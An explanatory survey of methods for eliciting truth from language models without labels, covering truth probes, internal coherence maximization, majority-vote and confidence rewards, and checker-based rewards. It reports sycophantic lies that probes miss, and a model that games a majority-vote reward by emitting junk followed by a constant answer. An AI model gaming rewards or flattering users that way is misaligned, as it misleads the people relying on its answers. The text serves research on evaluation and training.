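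A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt included her opinion of the review, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could simply be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matched the one Alice used, so the methods may not have found a representation of her beliefs.

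That explanation doesn't apply to their next experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the text. The task was to identify what a passage was about. The prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the right answer is "company", and it gave examples. Almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for passages about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA was less affected.

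An ordinary probe trained on labelled data avoided these failures and worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favoured them. The failures were also harder to produce in an instruction-tuned version of T5, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods picked it out.

### Which end is true, and whose truth is it?

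Even if CCS finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones, the loss does not specify which end is true. Thagard's network has the same problem, since a theory and its complete denial get the same score. Burns and colleagues tried labeling each end as true on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, so they used the correct answers to choose between the two.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" suggests using the word "and" to work out which end of the probe means true. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" at one end and "spiders are insects" at the other. One of these must be false, and whichever it is, "cats are mammals and spiders are insects" is false too. The end where the probe puts the combined statement should therefore be the false end, provided that the model processes "and" correctly. A few questions with known answers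 would also be enough, because there are only two options.

It is harder to establish whose view the direction represents, because a model may encode what several kinds of author would say. Alice's opinions can be as consistent as the facts, and the logic of "and" is the same in her beliefs as in anyone else's. The direction might also represent what a typical author would write. Saying that it represents the model's own view assumes that the model has one, which is disputed.

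Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on *TruthfulQA*, a test of common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the methods were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, though the effect was less systematic in other models. If the probe had been detecting what the model knew, the instruction should have made no difference. The instruction may have changed the kind of author whose answers the model was representing.

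### Few candidates, more constraints

No real dataset would have "Banana" at the end of half its questions. With ordinary prompts, CCS and PCA both found a feature that correlated well with the truth on several models, so truth is probably among the more salient features of a contrast pair. Burns has argued that there may be only a few consistent features of this kind. If so, researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's knowledge.

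Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Internet text reflects the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities, and representing many of them would be useful to a language model. Even with only two candidates, the right one could be hard to identify. One direction might represent the model's best estimate and the other what a human expert would say. The two could agree on every question people can check and differ only on the rest, which are the questions we would want the probe for.

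Another proposal, which Burns and colleagues left for future work, is to add more constraints. "A and B" should be true only if A and B both are, and rewording a question shouldn't change its answer. The first-letter feature would fail the rewording test, because "Are cats mammals?" starts with A and "Is a cat a mammal?" doesn't. These constraints would probably eliminate bananas and sheds as well, but they would do much less to eliminate Alice, whose beliefs could satisfy them all. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble, and researchers examined this concern with stress tests in 2026.

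### How far truth probes generalise

Much of the recent work on truth probes uses labelled statements. Labels determine which end of the probe's scale means true and rule out most irrelevant features, but they exist only for statements people can check. To be useful beyond those statements, a probe has to work on topics and phrasings that were not in its training data.

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 if the probe scores every true statement above every false one, 0.5 if it guesses at random, and 0 if it scores every false statement above every true one.

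Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report some of the more favourable results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama-2-7B, but they beat chance on four topics with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. More capable models therefore seem to represent truth more consistently, although beating chance is a weak test of this.

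Probes trained on simple factual statements also helped pick out correct answers to trivia questions. Of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B produced, 55% were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It would be useful as a filter because it rejected only 7% of the right answers, but it let through nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues caution that their probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely believe.

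Whether a probe can handle negation also depends on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. They ranked false sentences such as "Paris is not in France" above true ones such as "Paris is not in Australia", as a probe would if it had learned only which cities and countries go together. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues read the smaller Llama-3.1 at about layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the model still in transition between these two patterns, so part of the apparent difference between models may come from the choice of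 layer.

Failures on harder statements were more persistent. A probe trained on whether two listed cities are both in a given country scored only 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities are. A probe trained directly on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the information was present in the model, but in a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" changed the direction, and for simple facts the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

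Changes in wording that preserve meaning can also make truth harder to detect. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote statements with typos, stray punctuation and the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each rewritten set, so failures couldn't be blamed on probes having seen only normal text. On simple statements, the probes' AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. It fell just as steeply for questions that the model answered correctly. Negation didn't hurt performance when the probe had trained on negated statements, which suggests that failures with negation come more from the probe's training than from the model.

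These results only partly support the idea that scale will solve the problem. The representations of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, deteriorated fastest, while those of Gemma-3 4B barely deteriorated. But when Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether each statement was true, larger models were slightly more robust.

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that a truth direction learned from plain statements also worked in short conversations, but worked very poorly in longer ones where the lie came slightly earlier in the prompt.

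Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others, so a probe trained on geography or physics will tend to classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. The direction a probe finds seems to represent what is correct in the relevant setting, which need not be the real world.

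The same probes could barely distinguish sycophantic lies from honest answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test this, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed a relevant doctorate and stated a different answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. The training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot seems to be part of the cause. Probes trained on all the kinds of truth except ethics scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the pretrained version, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

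A probe trained on every category, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside many narrower ones, and that training on a single category usually fails to find the general ones. They recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected. They found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across all the categories, so even a search that found only truth directions would not have a unique answer.

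The model may not use the general direction, either. Shifting the activations of a smaller Llama model along directions specific to one category made it favour right answers over wrong ones by about 5% more on average, while shifting them along the general direction made it favour right answers by about 7% less.

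## Training a model on its own agreement: internal coherence maximization and majority-vote rewards

Truth probes read a model's activations without changing the model. Researchers have also looked for answers among a model's outputs that agree with one another, then trained the model to give those answers. On several benchmarks, this works about as well as training on the correct answers. But the improvement seems to come mostly from knowledge the model already had, and with enough training, agreement can keep rising while accuracy collapses.

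### A score for a set of labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels its own training data. The data are claims that a developer wants to classify, such as "this solution to the problem is correct". ICM searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The score is

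U = α × P − I,

where P is the mutual predictability of the labels, I counts the contradictions among them, and α is a weight, initially 50.

To compute P, ICM hides one label and shows the model all the other claims with their labels. It records the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label, repeats this for every label and adds up the results. For 100 labels, P is about −10.5 if the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9, and about −51 if it gives each a probability of 0.6. A high P means the labels follow a pattern the model can pick up from examples.

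A trivial pattern can also produce an excellent P. If every claim is labelled "true", a model that sees ninety-nine of them will confidently expect the hundredth to be labelled "true" as well. The term I penalises this using very simple rules. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and two replies can't each be better than the other.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

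- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are sixteen ways to label these claims, but only four mark exactly one claim about honesty and one about code as true. Of those four, the labelling that favours honesty and correct code should be the easiest for a model to predict, because both labels follow from the ordinary idea of harm. The opposite labelling is just as consistent, as it would be in Thagard's network or contrast-consistent search (CCS). Logic can't break this tie, but ICM can, because the pretrained model has learned from its training text what "harmless" usually means.

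When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on a task of comparing two replies, the search nearly always gave every example the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that the rules mainly prevent this kind of collapse.

A set of 2,560 claims has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, so ICM uses an approximate search based on simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck. It starts by labelling about eight claims at random. Then it repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the other labelled claims, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. ICM always keeps a change that raises the score, and keeps one that lowers it by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T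 is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and gradually falls. For a change that lowers the score by 5, this probability is 61% at the start but only about 1% after 2,560 steps.

The search can revisit claims it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

### Matching the answer key

The main tests used pretrained Llama models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the task was to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. In the Alpaca dataset, each user request came with two replies, and the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless one. A further test used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the one written by the man.

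| Task | Training on reference labels | Training on ICM's labels | Training on GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from individual human raters, which may be why ICM could beat them. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were "clearly too good to be true". They deleted the labels from the data file and reran the method, and one of them reproduced the findings on another model with separate code.

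TruthfulQA had been public for years, so the pretraining text may have included its answers. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this, but they point out that the pretrained models scored only about 60% on TruthfulQA and 48% on GSM8K when asked directly. The standard of correctness also varied by dataset. On Alpaca, the right answer was whatever most of four raters preferred, so the 68% score measures agreement with people. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the intermediate steps, so the standard depended partly on a language model.

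The blog-post task is the best evidence that ICM can recover knowledge that people lack. Five human annotators scored an estimated 60%, compared with 80% for ICM, even though the annotators' labels contained no contradictions. The model presumably did better because it had learned more about how men and women tend to write.

ICM can't recover a concept that isn't already salient in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They designed the test so that ICM would fail, and a developer who knew a few of the correct answers would notice the failure immediately. It would be harder to notice if the model had a salient concept close to the intended one, such as "what experts usually say" in place of "true".

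Another experiment hints at this risk. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. The models still performed better with ICM's labels, which Wen and colleagues suspect fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the errors in ICM's labels are probably ones the model was already inclined to make, and training on those labels would reinforce the errors.

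### An assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They had the pretrained model label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. To handle long conversations, they used a variant of ICM that divides the data into parts, trains on all but one part and relabels the part left out. They used the labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used those scores to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, using high-quality human labels instead.

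The two assistants performed equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and code. However, the scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they did not measure whether the replies were true.

In tests of the reward models themselves, the human-supervised version of the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model was more accurate on average than the ICM version when both used 5,000 pairs. On two difficult test sets, it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the reward models were close to guessing. The human labels supplied some information that the pretrained model either didn't have or didn't make salient. Human labels are expensive, though, and ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6%.

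### Coherence as the probability of a whole answer sheet

ICM never checks its labels against facts, so its success needs explaining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that covers ICM and several related methods, including one in which copies of a model debate without a judge.

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of an answer sheet, with one answer to every question, as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole sheet. This probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second answer given the first, and so on. In theory the order of the answers doesn't matter, but for real language models this is only approximately true. Coherence in this sense depends on how plausible each answer is by itself as well as on how much the answers support each other.

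In their example, the model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 0.7 is split equally among four combinations that pair mustard or another sauce on the burger with ketchup or another sauce on the fries, so each has 0.175. The mayonnaise sheet has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, and the sheet with mustard and ketchup has −2.51. The mayonnaise sheet therefore scores higher, although mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 0.35 against 0.3, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin.

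The example also shows a drawback that Qiu and colleagues don't discuss. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the mayonnaise sheet is the most likely to be completely correct, but it averages only 0.6 correct answers out of two, compared with 0.7 for mustard and ketchup. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible should therefore choose the less coherent sheet.

ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. In the example, everyone who has mayonnaise on one food has it on the other, so each answer has a probability of 1 given the other, and P is zero, its highest possible value. If only one person in a hundred ate this way, P would still be zero, but the coherence of the mayonnaise sheet would drop to −6.6. A closed set of rare beliefs that all predict one another, like the claims in a conspiracy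 theory, could therefore score very high on mutual predictability.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Because a good predictor is also a good compressor, coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits needed to write down the answer sheet, using a code based on the pretrained model. The mayonnaise sheet takes 1.74 bits, which rounds up to 2. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the sheet with the shortest description.

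Short descriptions help to generalise from known answers to unknown ones. Suppose a developer knows the right answers to N questions, drawn at random from a larger set, and picks the sheet that best balances accuracy on those questions against a short description. Let L be the number of bits that the completely correct sheet would need. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen sheet's accuracy on the full set is at least

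1 − √((4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, this guarantees 70% accuracy if L is 20 bits, but only 10% if L is 200 bits. Each right answer to which the model assigns a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits to L, so thirty of them make the guarantee nearly worthless. The guarantee holds for any model, even one trained on nonsense, but its strength depends on how much probability the model already assigns to the right answers.

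Qiu and colleagues' main theorem, which concerns the choice of model, is that a particular lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that produces the right answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation available. They acknowledge that a method with the best lower bound isn't necessarily the best method, because the bound may be far below what other methods achieve in practice. The bound also concerns the worst cases, and they haven't compared coherence with other ways of penalising complicated answers.

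The theorem also defines "accuracy" as agreement with answers drawn from the data-generating distribution, which can differ from truth. A pretrained model approximates the distribution of text, so where most text repeats a misconception, a model that fits the text closely will assign the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

The guarantee also requires known answers. ICM uses none, so N is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone should still have nearly the same effect, because the pretrained model has already absorbed a great deal of supervision from its training text. They support this with a heuristic argument.

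They also discuss the objection that a coherent conspiracy theory could win. They reply that most such theories contradict the pretraining text and so start with a low score, but concede that this may not be enough to single out the truth. The reply is reasonable for fringe beliefs, but not for errors that the pretraining text repeats. Krestnikov's small models, for instance, generally did not favor correct algebra over an equally common false rule.

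Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, but some of the results are encouraging. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing for groups of about five related maths problems. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them individually. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than they would be if they were unrelated. This measure, the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence, was higher for the honest solutions. A deceptive solution has to avoid facts that would expose it, which may make it fit badly with solutions to similar problems. It is unknown whether the method works on errors the model wasn't asked to make.

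In another experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems in light of its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to an average peak of 45.9%, but had fallen to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Each run peaked at a different time, and identifying the peak requires knowing the correct answers. In early trials, some runs collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so Qiu and colleagues had to keep mixing in the model's original predictions.

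### Stress tests

Truth is relatively easy to find in TruthfulQA and GSM8K because it is probably among the most noticeable differences between the claims, true and false claims both appear often, and every claim has a definite truth value. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages.

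They replaced ICM with a method that needs much less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. In this method, a model labels the data and then relabels it several times with its previous labels as examples. They also tested CCS, the simpler PCA method and an "easy-to-hard" probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

To test other salient features, they gave the model two solutions to a GSM8K problem and said that a professor favoured one of them, which they picked at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense by less than 2. This supports the idea that unsupervised methods follow whatever is most salient to the model, and that an expert's opinion is more salient than punctuation or tense. An expert's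 opinion is also more likely to appear in real data than the random words "banana" and "shed" that misled CCS.

The methods had even more trouble ignoring politics. The researchers asked the model whether claims from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. Training a model on such labels would reward it for taking a political side.

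Unbalanced data caused problems in a computer security test, where the methods had to rank safe sequences of commands above malicious ones. In practice, most available examples would be safe. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use those examples, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

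Unbalanced data should be especially harmful to CCS. If every claim in the training set is true, the text ending in "true" is always the correct one of the pair, so subtracting the average for each ending also removes the information about truth. As expected, CCS did much worse on GSM8K when it was trained only on correct solutions. The same reasoning applies to training only on incorrect solutions, but in that case CCS did as well as usual or better.

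Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K maths solutions with unanswerable questions about political values, such as whether the right to bear arms is a fundamental liberty. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% would mean that the method scored both kinds of claim the same way. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method was below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, which means that their scores were about as extreme for the political claims as for the maths.

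Two remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable across all the tests. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that some detected truth even if the most obvious feature was something else. On the PolitiFact claims, only combinations of PCA probes followed the facts more closely than the politics. The other remedy was to train a probe on unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones together. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers might not notice when these methods fail, because they would use them precisely where they have no right answers to check against.

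### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can reward agreement directly, without a separate labelling stage. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer each question 64 times. Their program treats the most common answer as correct, gives matching responses a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and updates the model. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions, though without their answers.

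The gains in mathematics were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, another set of problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems but only 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues think the model lacked the knowledge to learn from the harder ones.

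The trained models also did better than their own initial majority votes, so they weren't just copying those labels. As a model improves, its votes become more accurate and provide better labels for the next round.

The method helped even when most of the votes were wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched what an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts produce 12 three times and seven other wrong answers once each. 12 wins the vote and is wrongly rewarded, but the other seven answers correctly get no reward, so seven of the ten rewards are right. The model's errors on AIME were scattered like this, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of responses.

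That 92% makes the voting reward look more reliable than it is, since in the example seven rewards out of ten are correct, yet every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines the same puzzle over whole batches of questions instead of single ones, to see whether the errors in the voting reward have a component in common. If they don't, they presumably cancel out when training averages over many questions.

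The choice of model may explain part of the gains. Wen and colleagues point out that even random rewards improve the benchmark scores of Qwen models, and they attribute this to test data leaking into the training text. TTRL also improved the scores of Llama models, but usually by less.

### Longer training and collapse

Zuo and colleagues suggested that majority voting makes it harder for a model to exploit the reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested a nearly identical reward over longer training and found that a model could exploit it completely.

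At first their model, again Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved about as fast as one trained with the right answers. On two of the three training sets, it also reached the same peak. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 maths problems, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as the reward shot up. The model had started to produce an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training for longer on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse.

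A model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself every time and gets the maximum reward, and learning to do so can be easier than learning mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clear example from step 846 of training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, where two responses with wrong final answers received full reward. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0.

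A model can also collapse to a single answer on each question separately, without giving the same answer to every question. Suppose 40% of its responses to a question give one wrong answer, 35% give the right one and the rest are scattered. If each round of training doubles the odds of the leading answer, the wrong answer's share grows to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%, while the right answer's share shrinks to 5%. The right answer would have won in the same way if it had started with 40%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward of this kind pushes the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) likewise describes the process as a race between the leading answers.

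Other measurements fit this account. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the share of a model's responses that matched the majority answer during training on AIME problems. The share rose considerably faster when the model was rewarded for matching the majority answer than when it was rewarded for matching the correct one, which suggests that some of the extra agreement was on wrong answers.

Developers can avoid the worst of this by stopping early. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, which works but requires the kind of answers that the method was supposed to do without. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds the same early success and later collapse for rewards that models compute from their own outputs, but reports that small datasets prevent the collapse. That may partly explain why TTRL, which trained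 on small test sets, looked so stable.

### Rewarding confidence

Some methods reward a model's confidence instead of counting votes. They usually measure confidence with entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few options. With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 0.9. Rewarding low entropy encourages the model to concentrate its probability on one answer, but 90% confidence in a false answer gets the same reward as 90% confidence in a true one.

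Rewarding a model for confidence can still raise accuracy if the model already leans towards the right answer, for the same reason that majority voting can. Early in training, confidence and correctness are often correlated. But a confidence reward doesn't teach a model to report its confidence accurately, which would require comparing the reports with correct answers. If a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question, pushing its confidence to 99% makes its calibration worse even if its answers stay the same.

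*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* acknowledges that researchers have not settled when a model can safely learn from either kind of reward. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise observes that there has been no formal framework for predicting when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

### Which errors disagreement reveals

Measuring agreement among a model's answers can be more useful for detecting errors than for rewarding the model. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed a measure called semantic entropy to detect hallucinations. A program asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and calculates the entropy across the groups.

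Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the birth year of a minor poet, and it gives six different years, which appear three, two, two, one, one and one times. The semantic entropy is about 2.4 bits, a clear sign that the model is guessing. Errors like these are arbitrary, in that a new attempt is likely to produce a different one. Now suppose someone asks ten times what happens if you break a mirror, and every answer says, in different words, that you will have seven years of bad luck. The entropy is 3.3 bits if each distinct string counts as a separate answer, but the semantic entropy is zero. The model gives the same false answer every time, so repeating the question can't expose the error.

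Ten answers from one model aren't independent, since they all depend on the same training text. Their agreement shows that the model isn't guessing, but it is little evidence that the text was right.

Rewarding agreement also removes disagreement as a warning sign. Before training, a model that doesn't know the poet's birth year gives scattered answers, so a user who asks several times can see that something is wrong. Majority voting rewards whichever year is most common, and if training continues, the model will settle on that year. The semantic entropy of its answers then falls to zero, although it has learned nothing about the poet. Someone who can only compare the model's answers with each other can't distinguish this consistent error from knowledge.

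Several proposals try to make the vote more informative. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards everything except the winning answer, including correct answers that came second, and proposes estimating rewards from the whole distribution of answers. This might reward a correct answer that narrowly lost, but not one the model never produced. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, so a popular answer that fails the check can lose the vote.

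## Automatic checkers: proofs, tests and reference answers as rewards

Majority voting can reward a falsehood because it compares a model's answers only with each other. For some questions, a program can instead compare the answer with a key, run the code the model wrote, or check a proof line by line. The result doesn't depend on what the model or anyone else finds plausible.

Truth seems like a good training target where a program can check whether answers are correct. The usual alternative, a reward model, only predicts which answers people would prefer, and training can exploit its mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a deterministic checker has no such prediction errors. The guide lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and database lookups as areas suited to these checkers.

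The results so far support this argument. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) credits the mathematical success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to purely verifiable signals, and describes how other developers extended the method to code. Formal proof has advanced just as quickly. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of problems led by Google DeepMind, automated provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, a set of high-school-level problems. One prover, AlphaProof Nexus, has resolved nine problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. Anyone can run the checker on its proofs, so accepting them doesn't require trusting the prover.

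### From a verdict to a training signal

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function. As with the majority-vote reward, each attempt gets 1 or 0, but a checker decides which instead of a vote.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt by its "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the incorrect ones, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

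If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Correct attempts may be rare, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes exploration as the main difficulty. Every token in a successful attempt also gets the same credit, including any that contain mistakes.

### A matched final answer

The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. In the version that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model can reason at any length before putting its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the boxed answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer.

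Checking against a reference answer confirms only that the final answer matches. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and receives the full reward despite using a bad method. The method fails on most other fractions, so training on many problems should discourage it, but some unsound steps will persist if they often lead to the right answer. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaithRL* that rewarding only the outcome encourages overconfidence and spurious reasoning.

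The answer key can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a Python function that returns its answer, and a program scores the result. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

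The finished review found more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, addressing errors in 42% of the original set. Problems that take a researcher hours or days are unusually hard to check, so answer keys for school mathematics are probably much more accurate. But reference answers are most valuable for questions at the edge of what people can answer, where the keys seem to be least reliable.

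FrontierMath is a test, so its errors distorted scores rather than a training run. In training, a wrong answer key would often match none of the model's attempts, so every attempt would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. But if the model tended to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, training would reinforce that mistake and penalise the right answer.

### A test suite

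Many different programs can correctly solve the same task, so comparing a model's code with a reference text would make little sense. Developers instead run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. For example, the tests for a function that should return the larger of two numbers might check that it returns 5 for (2, 5) and 3 for (1, 3). A function that always returns the second number would pass both tests. Passing the tests shows how the program behaves on those inputs, and a developer has to judge how far that extends to others.

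SWE-bench Verified, once the standard benchmark for AI programming, uses tests from real software projects. Each task gives the model a problem report and the code as it stood before someone fixed it. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others should pass both before and after, to catch accidental damage. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

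OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails immediately.

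In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't request. One task describes a single bug in a function for modular roots, but its tests come from a change that fixed three issues. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

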